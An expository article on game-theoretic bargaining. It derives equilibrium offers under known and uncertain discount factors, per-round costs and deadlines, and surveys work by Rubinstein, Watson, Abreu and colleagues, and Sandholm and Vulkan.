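# Bargaining when deadlines and discount factors are uncertain

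## How discounting and deadlines set the offer when both sides know them

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory about how two parties split something they both want when each can block a deal and neither can impose one. Examples are a buyer and a seller haggling over a price, and a plaintiff and a defendant who would both rather settle than pay for a trial. Economists long attributed the outcome to "bargaining ability", which their models left out. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys a different approach, in which the parties are fully rational and equally skilled, and the split depends on how much each loses by waiting.

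Delay can reduce a deal's value gradually, because the good spoils or because money later is worth less than money now. A deal can also keep its full value until a deadline and then lose all of it. Many negotiations involve both, and negotiators are often unsure of the other side's discount rate or deadline. The theory of bargaining under that uncertainty builds on a simpler case, which has an exact formula for the equilibrium offer. In this case, both parties know how fast each side discounts and when the talks end, and each knows that the other knows.

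### A known last round

In the usual setting, two parties divide a pie of size 1 by making alternating offers. Party 1 proposes a division, and party 2 accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, party 2 makes the next proposal. Each round of delay multiplies every payoff by a discount factor d between 0 and 1, so with d = 0.9, half the pie is worth 0.5 in round one and 0.45 in round two. A more patient party has a higher d. The deadline, n, is the last round in which an agreement still has value; after it, both parties get nothing. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, start from this game in their work on negotiating software agents, and they give both parties the same d to simplify the notation.

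In *Bargaining Theory* (1972), the economist Ingolf Stahl solved finite games of this kind by backward induction, working from the last round to the first. Stahl's proposers choose from a fixed list of divisions, while in the version here they can propose any division. The method rules out empty threats because, at every step, each party does what is best for it from there on. Game theorists call strategies with this property a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

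Suppose only one round is left. A responder that refuses gets nothing, so it accepts any offer and the proposer keeps the whole pie. An offer of exactly zero leaves the responder indifferent, but MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a set of lecture notes on negotiation, shows that the responder must still accept in equilibrium. If the responder refused zero, the proposer would have no best offer, because for any positive offer, a smaller one would also be accepted and would leave the proposer with more.

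With two rounds, party 2 proposes last. If it refuses party 1's opening offer, it takes the whole pie, which has by then shrunk to d. Party 1 must therefore offer it d, and keeps 1 − d. With three rounds, party 1 proposes last. If party 2 refuses the opening offer, it becomes the first proposer in a two-round game over a pie of size d, which is worth d(1 − d) to it. Party 1 therefore offers d(1 − d) and keeps 1 − d + d².

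The same step works at any length. Write S(k) for the proposer's share of the current pie when k rounds remain. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer with k − 1 rounds left, which is worth d × S(k − 1) to it now. The proposer offers exactly this, so

S(k) = 1 − d × S(k − 1), with S(1) = 1.

Unrolling the recursion gives the first mover's share in a game of n rounds:

1 − d + d² − d³ + … up to n terms, which equals (1 − (−d)ⁿ)/(1 + d).

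For d = 0.9 the first mover gets the whole pie when there is one round, 0.1 when there are two, 0.91 with three and 0.181 with four. The swings die down slowly, towards about 0.526. How slowly depends on d:

| Rounds | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.990 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.181 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.666 | 0.343 | 0.048 |
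| 11 | 0.667 | 0.691 | 0.952 |
| No limit | 0.667 | 0.526 | 0.503 |

The parties agree in round one, however many rounds are allowed. They never reach the later rounds, but those rounds determine what refusing an offer is worth.

If the parties have different discount factors, d₁ and d₂, the same reasoning gives party 1 a share of 1 − d₂ with two rounds and 1 − d₂ + d₁d₂ with three. Party 1's patience doesn't affect its share in the two-round case because it would gain nothing by reaching round two.

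### What an error of one round costs

Adding one round to a game of n rounds raises the first mover's share by dⁿ if n is even and lowers it by dⁿ if n is odd. With d = 0.9, going from three rounds to four lowers the share by 0.729 of the pie. A party that is wrong only about the deadline, and only by one round, can therefore mistake a very strong position for a very weak one.

The two possible mistakes lead to different losses. Suppose the talks last three rounds but party 1 believes they last four. It asks for 0.181 when it could have had 0.91, and party 2 accepts, gaining the 0.729 that party 1 gives up. Now suppose the talks last four rounds but party 1 believes they last three. It asks for 0.91. Party 2, who knows the true deadline, refuses and becomes the first proposer in a three-round game over a pie of size 0.9. If party 1 has learned the truth by then, it accepts 0.09 of that pie,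 worth 0.081. This is 0.1 less than it would have got with the right opening offer, but party 2 gains nothing from the mistake, because it gets 0.819 either way.

*Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes an agent for GLEE, a benchmark in which language models play economic games. It reports that plain backward induction "oscillates by round parity" when a discount factor is close to one. The agent moves the finite-game share towards the share for a game without a deadline, and relies mainly on the exact result only when the last round is near. The paper also reports that games with supposedly unlimited rounds stopped at a hidden cap around round 99 or 100. With a common discount factor of 0.99, the exact formula gives the first mover a share of 0.688 if the cap is 99 and 0.319 if it is 100. Damping these swings looks sensible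 to me as engineering, though it gives up the equilibrium of the game as stated.

Losing track of the round does not necessarily hurt a party. Wittbrodt (2025), in *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal*, shows that a responder who does not know which round it is may rationally refuse an offer that is in fact final.

### No last round at all

Backward induction needs a last round to start from. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, solved the game without one. Suppose party 1 always asks for x when it proposes, and party 2, when it proposes, always leaves party 1 a share y. Each offer should make the responder just willing to accept. Party 1 can refuse y and get x a round later, so y = d₁x. Party 2 can refuse 1 − x and get 1 − y a round later, so 1 − x = d₂(1 − y). Putting the first equation into the second gives the first mover's share:

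x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

If d₁ = 0.9 and d₂ = 0.5, party 1 gets 0.5/0.55, or 0.909. If party 2 is as patient as party 1, with d₂ = 0.9, party 1 gets 0.1/0.19, or 0.526. If the impatient party opens instead, with d₁ = 0.5 and d₂ = 0.9, party 1 gets only 0.1/0.55, or 0.182. When the discount factors are equal, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + d), which is also the limit of party 1's share in the finite game as n grows.

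It is easy to check that these offers form an equilibrium, but harder to show that there is no other. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof due to Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Suppose the pie has size 1. Let m be the least that party 1 can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it proposes first, and M the most that party 2 can get when it proposes first. Party 2 can never expect more than d₂M from refusing, so party 1 can always secure 1 − d₂M, and m is at least that. Party 1 can always refuse and get at least d₁m, so M is at most 1 − d₁m. Together, these inequalities imply that m is at least (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂). The mirror-image argument shows that the most party 1 can get is at most the same number, so party 1's share must equal it.

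Agreement is again immediate because delay would destroy part of the pie. The proposer can always offer the responder what waiting is worth to it and keep what delay would have destroyed.

The theorem depends on how finely the parties can divide the money and on the form their impatience takes. Binmore and colleagues point out that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents and their common discount factor is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium outcome, because waiting a round reduces the dollar's value by less than a cent. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018) proves in *Time Preferences and Bargaining* that a weak form of present bias, meaning extra weight on the present over any later time, is enough for a unique equilibrium with no delay. Some preferences that violate this condition produce further equilibria in which offers rise gradually and the parties agree late.

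The first mover's share comes partly from patience and partly from the advantage of moving first, which disappears as the rounds get shorter. If r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which the parties discount per unit of time, party 1's share tends to r₂/(r₁ + r₂). For the parties with factors 0.9 and 0.5, it falls from 0.909 with full-length rounds to 0.868 in this limit. Equally patient parties split the pie in half in the same limit.

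This result does not hold when there is a fixed deadline. As more rounds are fitted in before the deadline, the first mover's share tends to (1 + D)/2 if it also makes the last offer, and to (1 − D)/2 if the other party does, where D is the fraction of a payoff's value that remains after discounting over the whole of the talks. With D = 0.9, these shares are 0.95 and 0.05. Faster offers therefore remove the advantage of making the first offer but not the advantage of making the last.

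### Costs per round, and two kinds of deadline

A discount factor takes a proportion of whatever a party is going to receive, so a party with a large share loses more from delay than a party with a small one. (A constant chance p that the talks collapse after each refusal works similarly, with 1 − p in place of d.) A per-round cost is a flat charge, like a lawyer's daily fee, and it leads to far more extreme results. Rubinstein showed that party 1 gets the entire pie if its cost per round is lower than party 2's, and only an amount equal to party 2's cost if its own is higher. If party 1's cost is 0.01 and party 2's is 0.02, party 1 therefore gets everything, and swapping the costs leaves it with 0.01. A small change in a discount factor has a much smaller effect. Lowering party 2's factor from 0.9 to 0.89, for example, moves party 1's share from 0.526 to 0.553. When the per-round costs are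 equal there are many equilibria, and if the common cost is small some of them involve delay.

In the MIT notes, a plaintiff and a defendant take turns proposing a settlement. Each pays a lawyer by the day, and a judge decides the case if they fail to settle. Working back from the trial, the plaintiff can add the defendant's daily cost to its proposed settlement one day before, and the defendant can subtract the plaintiff's daily cost the day before that. Each two-day step therefore shifts the settlement by the difference between their daily costs, in favour of the party with the lower cost. A trial date limits how far these shifts can add up, but without one they can continue until the party with the lower cost gets everything.

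The same example shows how a deadline affects offers when missing it does not leave both sides with nothing. Suppose the judge would award 100, a trial would cost each side 20, and each day of talks costs each side 1. If the defendant makes the last offer before the trial, it offers 80, which is what the plaintiff would net in court. If the plaintiff makes the last offer, it asks for 120, which is what the defendant would pay in total. When the plaintiff also makes the opening offer, the two sides settle for 81 in the first case and 120 in the second, and a single extra day of talks can move them from one to the other by changing who makes the last offer.

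A trial date is a common deadline because it ends the talks for both parties. A private deadline applies to only one party and is unknown to the other, as when a buyer must have a car by Friday. Even if both parties knew each other's deadlines, separate deadlines would work differently from a common one. A party gains nothing from an agreement reached after its own deadline. If it walks away, its deadline in effect ends the talks for both. If it stays and accepts any offer because it has nothing at stake, the party with more time can hold out for almost the whole surplus. A model with private deadlines must specify which of these happens, since that assumption can determine which party is in the stronger position.

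### Types, beliefs and sequential equilibrium

A party that does not know the other's discount factor, cost or deadline cannot tell what a refusal is worth to the other side, so it cannot start the recursion. John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68 introduced the standard solution, which treats the unknown party as one of several possible types, drawn by chance at the start. That party knows its own type, while the other has only a prior belief that assigns a probability to each type.

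When parties have private information, their offers and answers carry information. Fudenberg and Tirole (1983), in *Sequential Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, analysed an early example with two parties and two periods. A weak party may gain by acting as a strong one would, and a strong party may have to do something costly to show that it is not bluffing. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain strikes and long lawsuits in this way. They also distinguish uncertainty about whether a trade is worth making from uncertainty about patience. In the first case, a theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite rules out full efficiency under any procedure with voluntary participation and no outside subsidy. Uncertainty about discount factors or delay costs does not rule it out, because splitting the pie in half at once would waste nothing,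 whatever the parties' types, so any delay in that case comes from the way they bargain.

A two-round game with per-round costs shows the choice between a pooling offer and a screening offer. Party 1 loses 0.1 from a round of delay. Party 2 loses either 0.5, which makes it weak, or 0.1, which makes it strong, and party 1 believes it is weak with probability 0.6. Party 2 would take the whole pie in round two, so refusing the opening offer is worth 0.5 to the weak type and 0.9 to the strong type. Party 1 can make a pooling offer of 0.9, which both types accept, and keep 0.1 for certain. Or it can make a screening offer of 0.5, which only the weak type accepts. Screening gives party 1 half the pie with probability 0.6 and a loss of 0.1 otherwise, or 0.26 on average. It is better than pooling when the probability that party 2 is weak is above one third, but it causes a delay whenever party 2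 is strong.

After a rejection of the screening offer, party 1 knows that it faces the strong type, and its belief that party 2 is weak drops from 0.6 to zero. In a longer game, this gives the weak type a reason to bluff by rejecting the offer too. Suppose the weak type rejects one time in three and the strong type always rejects. The probability that party 2 is weak and rejects is then 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, and the probability that it is strong and rejects is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the probability that party 2 is weak after a rejection is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. A rejection is still evidence of strength, but it is weaker evidence than when the weak type never bluffs.

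Bayes' rule is undefined after an action that has zero probability in equilibrium. If both types were sure to accept a pooling offer and party 2 rejected it, the formula would divide zero by zero. Party 1 would still need a belief about party 2's type to choose its next offer. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced the solution concept that most of this literature uses. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs such that every action is best given the beliefs, and the beliefs are consistent with the strategies. Consistency means that beliefs follow Bayes' rule on the path that the strategies produce. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) sets out the procedure for beliefs off that path, which is to apply Bayes' rule to strategies that give every action some positive probability and let those strategies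 approach the equilibrium.

This restricts beliefs only weakly. Suppose the weak type rejects the pooling offer by mistake with a tiny probability e, and the strong type does so with probability e². As e shrinks, a rejection becomes almost conclusive evidence of weakness. If the two probabilities are swapped, it becomes almost conclusive evidence of strength. Both beliefs pass the test, and so does any belief in between.

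That freedom allows many equilibria. Binmore and colleagues analyze a game without a deadline in which party 2's per-round cost is either above party 1's (the weak type) or below it (the strong type). If party 1's cost is 0.1, the weak type's is 0.2, the strong type's is 0.05, and the two types are equally likely, the paper's conditions allow any opening demand between 0.1 and 0.95 to be the one that both types accept immediately. Each of these equilibria depends on party 1 believing that any unexpected move by party 2 is a sign of weakness, which deters both types from asking for more. Narrowing the range requires a further rule about which beliefs are reasonable. Several such rules had been proposed by 1989, but Binmore and colleagues thought it premature to recommend any of them for general use in economics.

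## One pie and an unknown discount factor

*A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (Rubinstein, 1985) studies the alternating-offers game without a deadline when party 2's discount factor is private. Party 2 is either impatient (the weak type), with discount factor w, or patient (the strong type), with a higher discount factor s. Party 1 knows only that party 2 is impatient with probability p. Both parties know party 1's discount factor, d.

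When d = 0.9, w = 0.5 and s = 0.9, party 1 would ask for 0.909 of the pie from an opponent it knew to be weak and 0.526 from one it knew to be strong, and either would accept at once. If party 1 doesn't know the opponent's type, it has to choose between a pooling offer and a screening offer.

Rubinstein's main theorem is that, under some restrictions on beliefs, the game has one equilibrium outcome for almost every value of p. If p is below a cut-off, party 1 makes an offer that both types accept. If p is above it, party 1 makes a screening offer, which the weak type accepts and the strong type refuses. The strong type then makes a counteroffer that party 1 accepts. The talks therefore end by the second round.

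### What a counteroffer can prove

Most of the restrictions concern what party 1 may conclude when party 2 refuses an offer and makes a counteroffer. Li (2008), in *Information Collection in Bargaining*, restates them in a form that covers discount factors:

- Once party 1 is certain of party 2's type, it stays certain.
- If the counteroffer would leave the strong type better off than accepting, but the weak type worse off, party 1 concludes that party 2 is strong (unless it was already certain of the opposite).
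- If the counteroffer would leave both types better off than accepting, party 1 does not raise its estimate of the chance that party 2 is weak. Li's version is slightly stricter and keeps the estimate where it was.
- If party 1 expects exactly as much from refusing an offer as from accepting it, it accepts.
- Neither type of party 2 offers party 1 less than a known strong type would. This stops the types from signalling through offers that party 1 is sure to refuse.

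Suppose p is 0.6 and party 1 asks for 0.833, which leaves party 2 with 0.167. Party 2 refuses and proposes that party 1 take 0.70. Party 2 would then get 0.30 a round later, which is worth 0.15 to the weak type and 0.27 to the strong type. Only the strong type could gain by refusing 0.167 and making this offer, so party 1 concludes that it faces the strong type and accepts.

Suppose party 2 proposes that party 1 take only 0.60. The remaining 0.40 is worth 0.20 to the weak type and 0.36 to the strong type. Both types would gain, so party 1 can't tell from the counteroffer which type it faces. It still thinks party 2 is probably weak, expects to do better by continuing, and refuses. The strong type therefore has to concede enough that the weak type would not want to copy it, which in this example means leaving party 1 with 0.665.

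### The cut-off belief

Let x be the share that party 1 asks for in a screening offer, and y the share that the strong type's counteroffer leaves to party 1. Two conditions determine them. First, the weak type must be just willing to accept x rather than refuse and make the strong type's counteroffer:

1 − x = w(1 − y).

Second, party 1 must be just willing to accept y while it still assigns probability p to the weak type. If it refused, it would ask for x in the next round. The weak type would accept, and the strong type would refuse and offer y again a round after that. So

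y = p × d × x + (1 − p) × d² × y.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

y = pd(1 − w)/(1 − d² + pd(d − w)).

When p is 1, this reduces to d(1 − w)/(1 − dw), which is the share that a known weak type would offer party 1. As p falls, so does y. A known strong type would offer party 1 d(1 − s)/(1 − ds), and screening is the equilibrium as long as y is above that number. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the cut-off:

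p* = (1 + d)(1 − s)/(1 − w + d(1 − s)).

For d = 0.9, w = 0.5 and s = 0.9, this is 0.19/0.59, or 0.322. If party 1 thinks the chance of a weak opponent is below 32.2%, it asks for 0.526 and both types accept immediately. If the chance is higher, it screens:

| Chance that party 2 is weak | Party 1's opening demand | Party 1's share in the strong type's counteroffer | Party 1's average payoff | Average payoff if party 1 knew the type |
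|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.526 | No counteroffer | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| 0.4 | 0.769 | 0.539 | 0.599 | 0.679 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.665 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| 0.8 | 0.877 | 0.753 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| 0.9 | 0.894 | 0.788 | 0.875 | 0.871 |

At the cut-off, the opening demand jumps from 0.526 to 0.737. Party 1's average payoff doesn't jump, because the strong type starts refusing at the same point. The weak type's share drops from 0.474 to 0.263.

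The cut-off is lower when the strong type is more patient (0.174 at s = 0.95), because an offer that satisfies the strong type then leaves party 1 less of the pie. It is higher when the weak type is more patient (0.655 at w = 0.8), because party 1 then extracts less by screening.

Rubinstein left open whether party 1 would benefit from learning party 2's type. The last two columns show that, in this example, it would benefit if p were below about 0.73 and lose slightly if p were above that, assuming party 2 also knew that party 1 had learned the type. At p = 0.9, the strong type has to leave party 1 with 0.788 to prove its strength. After a round of delay, that is worth 0.709 to party 1, which is more than the 0.526 it would get from a known strong type. When party 2 is weak, party 1's uncertainty lowers its payoff only from 0.909 to 0.894.

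Li extends the model by letting party 1 postpone the talks and collect one noisy signal per round about party 2's type. Both parties see each signal. Party 1 collects none if p is very high or very low. For some preferences, it keeps collecting signals until it is sure enough of party 2's type before making an offer. The delay comes from collecting signals, and once the offers begin, the talks still end within two rounds.

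The theorem also requires that the weak type would want to pass for the strong one. It must prefer waiting a round for the division that party 1 would propose to a known strong type over immediately getting the division that it would itself propose if party 1 knew it was weak. With discount factors, this condition is ws(1 − dw) > 1 − ds. In the example, the two sides are 0.2475 and 0.19, so the condition holds. If d and s stay at 0.9, it fails when w is below about 0.28 or above about 0.83. The condition becomes easier to satisfy as rounds get shorter, and it holds for any two different discount rates once the rounds are short enough.

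As rounds become very short, the cut-off approaches 2r/(r + R), where r is the strong type's discount rate per unit of time and R is the weak type's. In the limit, Party 1's patience no longer affects the cut-off, which falls to 0.264 in the example. The strong type still refuses the first offer, but this delays agreement by only one very short round, so this equilibrium does not explain strikes or long lawsuits.

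With costs per round in place of discount factors, a small change in belief can have a much larger effect. Binmore and colleagues give the corresponding theorem. Suppose a round costs party 1 0.1, the weak type 0.2 and the strong type 0.05. The cut-offs are then at one half and two thirds:

- If p is below one half, party 1 asks for 0.05 and both types accept.
- If p is between one half and two thirds, party 1 gets 0.2 from the weak type immediately, or nothing from the strong type a round later.
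- If p is above two thirds, it gets the whole pie from the weak type, or 0.8 from the strong type a round later.

Party 1's average payoff therefore jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 as p passes two thirds.

### When every surprise looks like weakness

Without the restrictions on beliefs, the game has many other equilibria. With the earlier discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and p equal to 0.2, party 1 asks for 0.526 in Rubinstein's equilibrium. Suppose instead that both parties expect party 1 to ask for 0.70 and party 2 to accept. Suppose also that party 1 would take any refusal as proof that party 2 was weak, and would never revise that belief.

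If the strong type refused, party 1 would insist on the terms for a weak type. The strong type could then do no better than leave party 1 with 0.818 and keep 0.182, which is worth 0.164 after the delay. Accepting the demand gives it 0.30, so it accepts, and the weak type has even more reason to. Party 1 has no reason to ask for more than 0.70, because the weak type is too unlikely for screening to be worthwhile. Neither type refuses, so party 1 never gets evidence against its belief.

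The same reasoning works for every demand from 0.526 to 0.836. Many equilibria of the game with costs per round depend on the same kind of belief, which Binmore and colleagues call optimistic.

Rubinstein's restrictions rule out the equilibrium at 0.70. The strong type can refuse and propose that party 1 take 0.60. The remaining 0.40 is worth 0.36 to the strong type, more than the 0.30 it refused, but only 0.20 to the weak type. Party 1 must therefore conclude that party 2 is strong, and it accepts.

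Optimistic beliefs can also support very long delays. Binmore and colleagues build an example from three equilibria of the kind just described. Suppose the costs per round are 0.01 for party 1, 0.02 for the weak type and 0.005 for the strong type, and the two types are equally likely. Each party demands the whole pie for 32 rounds, after which party 1 asks for 0.34 and party 2 accepts. If party 1 asks for less early, the parties switch to an equilibrium in which party 1 gets only 0.01. If party 2 is the first to ask for less, they switch to one in which party 1 asks for 0.995.

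Party 1 gets 0.34 minus 0.32 in waiting costs, or 0.02, which is still better than 0.01. The weak type also ends up with 0.02, and would lose slightly by giving in early. When party 2 is weak, the parties waste 96% of the pie, and party 1 learns nothing about party 2 while they wait. Shorter rounds do not reduce the waste, because if each round takes half as long and has half the waiting cost, the parties can sit through about twice as many.

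Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein argued in 1988 that equilibria like this are unreasonable. They required party 2 to behave the same way as long as party 1's belief about party 2's type stayed the same. In the game with costs per round, this requirement leads to agreement by the second round. Binmore and colleagues reply that the rule restricts more than it seems to. If a party's strategy is to offer an even split, but so far it has always demanded 60%, its opponent must still expect an even split in the next round.

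Rubinstein's own restrictions also have the odd feature that a tougher counteroffer can be weaker evidence of strength. In the example with p = 0.6, party 2 could prove its strength by leaving party 1 with 0.70, but not by leaving it with 0.60. If a tougher counteroffer always had to be at least as good evidence of strength as a milder one, the strong type could leave party 1 with 0.60 and still convince it, so the screening outcome would no longer be an equilibrium.

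Bikhchandani (1992), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information*, re-examined Rubinstein's game using monotonicity restrictions on beliefs after unexpected moves. Like Rubinstein, Bikhchandani wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on optimistic beliefs, but the results were very different. According to *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015), Bikhchandani's conditions rule out all of Rubinstein's solutions in the game with costs per round, and they can produce delay. An equilibrium is guaranteed to exist under these conditions only if the waiting costs of party 1 and both types of party 2 are similar enough. Two sets of restrictions with the same aim therefore lead to different conclusions about whether private information delays agreement, which makes it hard to treat Rubinstein's cut-off as a general prediction about bargaining.

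Changing the procedure can also cause delay. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, which Binmore and colleagues summarise, party 2 can choose how long to wait before making a counteroffer, and party 1 can't make a new offer in the meantime. If the weak type is likely enough, party 1 demands the whole pie. The weak type accepts, but the strong type waits until the weak type would have lost the value of an entire pie by waiting, then offers party 1 nothing, and party 1 accepts. If the weak type loses 0.02 of the pie per unit of time, the strong type waits for 50 units. Shorter rounds do not shorten this wait, because its length depends on how much the weak type would lose by copying it.

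### When neither side knows the other's discount factor

Watson (1998), in *Alternating-Offer Bargaining with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, studied the game in which both discount rates are private. The paper characterises the whole set of average payoffs that can arise, rather than selecting one equilibrium, and bounds the agreements that the parties can reach. It does so for perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a close relative of sequential equilibrium, and for a weaker concept that requires only that the parties reason well about each other's incentives.

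Party 1's share lies between two shares calculated for known discount factors. The lower bound is what its most impatient type would get against party 2's most patient type, and the upper bound is what its most patient type would get against party 2's most impatient type. If each party's discount factor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, party 1's share as first proposer would be between 0.182 and 0.909. This range narrows only if the possible discount factors are closer together.

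The bounds also limit delay. Suppose both parties' true discount factor is 0.9. Party 1 can secure 0.182 by making an acceptable opening offer, and party 2 can secure 0.164 by refusing and then making an acceptable offer, for a total of about 0.345. After 11 rounds of delay, the entire pie is worth only 0.314 to them, so they would not both wait for an agreement that was certain to come that late, though they might both wait ten rounds. Two parties with discount factors of 0.5 would wait one round at most. If the possible discount factors are close together, both parties can secure nearly everything they could hope for, so the bounds allow little delay.

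Watson's main result, called lopsided convergence, concerns parties who are almost sure of each other's discount rates but still think that very different rates are possible. Compared with the outcome when rates are known, a party can lose a great deal from a slight chance that it is weak, but it can't gain from a slight chance that it is strong.

The game with one private discount factor shows how a party can lose in this way. In the equilibria with optimistic beliefs, party 1 can demand as much as 0.836 when party 2 has only a 0.2 probability of being weak, and the same demand works at a probability of 0.01. A party 2 that is almost certainly patient can then end up with 0.164, although it would get 0.474 if its patience were known. The small chance of weakness matters because it lets party 1 believe that party 2 is weak when party 2 refuses an offer.

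### Adding a small chance of obstinacy

Abreu and colleagues address the problem of many equilibria by changing the set of possible opponents, rather than by restricting beliefs after unexpected moves. In their model, party 2 again has one of two discount rates and party 1's is known. Each party also has a small chance of being an obstinate type, which holds to a fixed demand and accepts nothing less. Party 1 states its demand first, and party 2 then states its own. Ordinary parties imitate obstinate ones because a party that later changes its demand reveals that it is not obstinate, and in equilibrium it then has to accept the other side's demand at once.

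If party 1 demands a, party 2 demands b, and the two add up to more than 1, each waits for the other to give in. Giving in gives party 2 a share of 1 − a. Waiting costs it r₂(1 − a) per unit of time, where r₂ is its discount rate, and it gains a + b − 1 if party 1 gives in first. For party 2 to be indifferent between waiting and giving in, party 1 must give in at the rate

r₂(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

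Likewise, party 2 gives in at the rate r₁(1 − b)/(a + b − 1). A party that demands more gives in more slowly, because its opponent has less to lose by waiting.

The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. In equilibrium, both parties must become certain about each other at the same moment. If one party's reputation would grow too slowly for that, it has to give in at the start with some probability, so that holding out past the start is stronger evidence of obstinacy. As the chance of obstinacy shrinks towards zero, this probability rises towards one. To avoid this position, party 2 makes a counterdemand slightly more modest than the one that would make both reputations grow at the same rate, and party 1 then almost always gives in immediately.

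The terms depend only on the patient type's discount rate, even if that type is unlikely. Suppose party 2 is impatient with probability 0.9. In the first phase of the standoff, the impatient type gives in, until the chance that party 2 is impatient has dropped to zero. In the second, the patient type gives in, until only an obstinate party 2 could still be holding out. If neither side gives in at the start, the first phase takes up a sixth of the longest possible standoff when the chance of an obstinate party 2 is one in a million, and a twelfth when it is one in a trillion. If that chance is small enough, almost all of the standoff would be against the patient type.

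In the limit, party 1 gets r/(r₁ + r), where r is the patient type's discount rate. Party 1 would get the same share against an opponent known to be patient when rounds are very short. In the running example, party 1 and the patient type discount at the same rate, so party 1 gets half the pie whatever the value of p. When the patient type is unlikely, Rubinstein's restrictions give party 1 much more, about 0.84 of the pie with p = 0.9 and very short rounds. Under both approaches there is almost no delay, but they differ in who benefits from party 1's uncertainty.

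The result assumes that the set of obstinate demands is finite and that neither party's chance of being obstinate becomes vanishingly small compared with the other's. It also depends on the obstinate types being stationary, meaning that they state their demands immediately and never change them. If party 2 stays silent for a while, it reveals that it is not obstinate and loses its reputation, so it can't use silence to show that it is patient.

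Abreu and colleagues next allow some obstinate versions of party 2 to wait before making their first demand, so waiting no longer reveals that party 2 is not obstinate. The patient type can tolerate a longer wait than the impatient type. In the running example, each unit of waiting reduces the value of the impatient type's eventual share by half, and the patient type's by a tenth. As before, a small chance of obstinacy selects a single outcome in the limit, but that outcome can now involve substantial delay.

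When it does, the impatient type may accept party 1's demand at the start, make the counterdemand that would suit a known impatient type almost immediately, or wait and then make the patient type's counterdemand. The patient type stays silent for longer, but during one period either type might speak, so silence never separates the two completely. As the chance of obstinacy shrinks, the period in which the patient type might speak becomes very short, but the silence before it does not.

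If its opponent is likely enough to be the patient type, party 1's opening demand is only what it would get from a known patient opponent, and they agree almost at once. If the patient type is unlikely enough, party 1 asks for more and accepts the risk of a long wait. The larger demand is most attractive when the two types differ greatly in patience. For some probabilities in between, party 1 passes up the larger demand, even though it would have a chance of immediate success, because the likely delay would reduce its payoff too much. Party 1's payoff now changes continuously with the probability of each type, whereas with stationary obstinate types that probability had no effect.

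The order of the opening demands may also matter. With a rich set of stationary types, Abreu and colleagues conclude that it makes little difference who speaks first, but they have no such result for the model in which party 2 can delay its demand.

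## Private deadlines when offers can be made at any time

Unlike a party whose patience is unknown, a party with a firm deadline must eventually stop bargaining. In *Bargaining with Deadlines*, Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) study two software agents that divide a pie, each with a firm, private deadline. Either agent can make or accept an offer at any moment, without waiting for a turn.

The game has only one sequential equilibrium outcome. Both parties wait until the earlier of the two deadlines, and the party that faces it then gives the other the whole pie. They never agree to share it, even if they can randomise.

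Suppose that each deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between time 0 and time 1, independently of the other. A party with a deadline of 0.6 gets the whole pie with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. Its prospects get worse as it waits. If the other party hasn't conceded by time 0.3, its deadline must lie between 0.3 and 1, and the chance of outlasting it is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. By time 0.5, the chance falls to 0.2.

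On average, the first deadline arrives at time one third. Before learning their deadlines, both parties would expect half the pie, so an even split at the start would give them the same average payoff without delay or risk. Once each party knows only its own deadline, they can no longer reach that agreement.

### Why neither party accepts a split

Suppose one party can propose an even split at time 0, and both wait for the first deadline if the other refuses. A party with a deadline of 0.6 expects more than half from waiting, so it doesn't propose. Only a party with a deadline below 0.5 would propose the split.

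The recipient can infer from the offer that the other party's deadline is below 0.5. If the recipient's own deadline is 0.3, it would have been glad to get half the pie before it saw the offer, because it expected only a 30% chance of outlasting the other party. It now puts that chance at 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so it refuses. It would accept only if its own deadline were below 0.25.

A refused offer leaves the proposer no worse off, because the two then wait as they would have anyway. The proposer therefore needs to consider only what happens if the recipient accepts. The recipient accepts only if its deadline is below 0.25. A proposer with a deadline of 0.2 would outlast 80% of such recipients and get the whole pie from them, so it should wait rather than offer half. Only a proposer with a deadline below 0.125 should make the offer. The recipient should then accept only if its deadline is below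 0.0625, and the limit keeps halving until no type is left that would offer or accept.

The same reasoning works for uneven splits and for other distributions of deadlines. Suppose that some types on each side would settle for a given division before their deadlines. The one with the latest deadline would outlast everyone it could settle with, so it would do better to hold out. Once that type holds out, the one with the next latest deadline is in the same position. The argument needs ties to be very unlikely. If both parties' deadlines fell at exactly time 1, neither could outlast the other, and an even split would be stable.

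In Rubinstein's game with an unknown discount factor, the strong type can prove its strength with a counteroffer that the weak type wouldn't want to copy. A party with a late deadline can't prove its strength this way. A party loses nothing by refusing an offer before its deadline, so one with an early deadline can refuse just as firmly until then.

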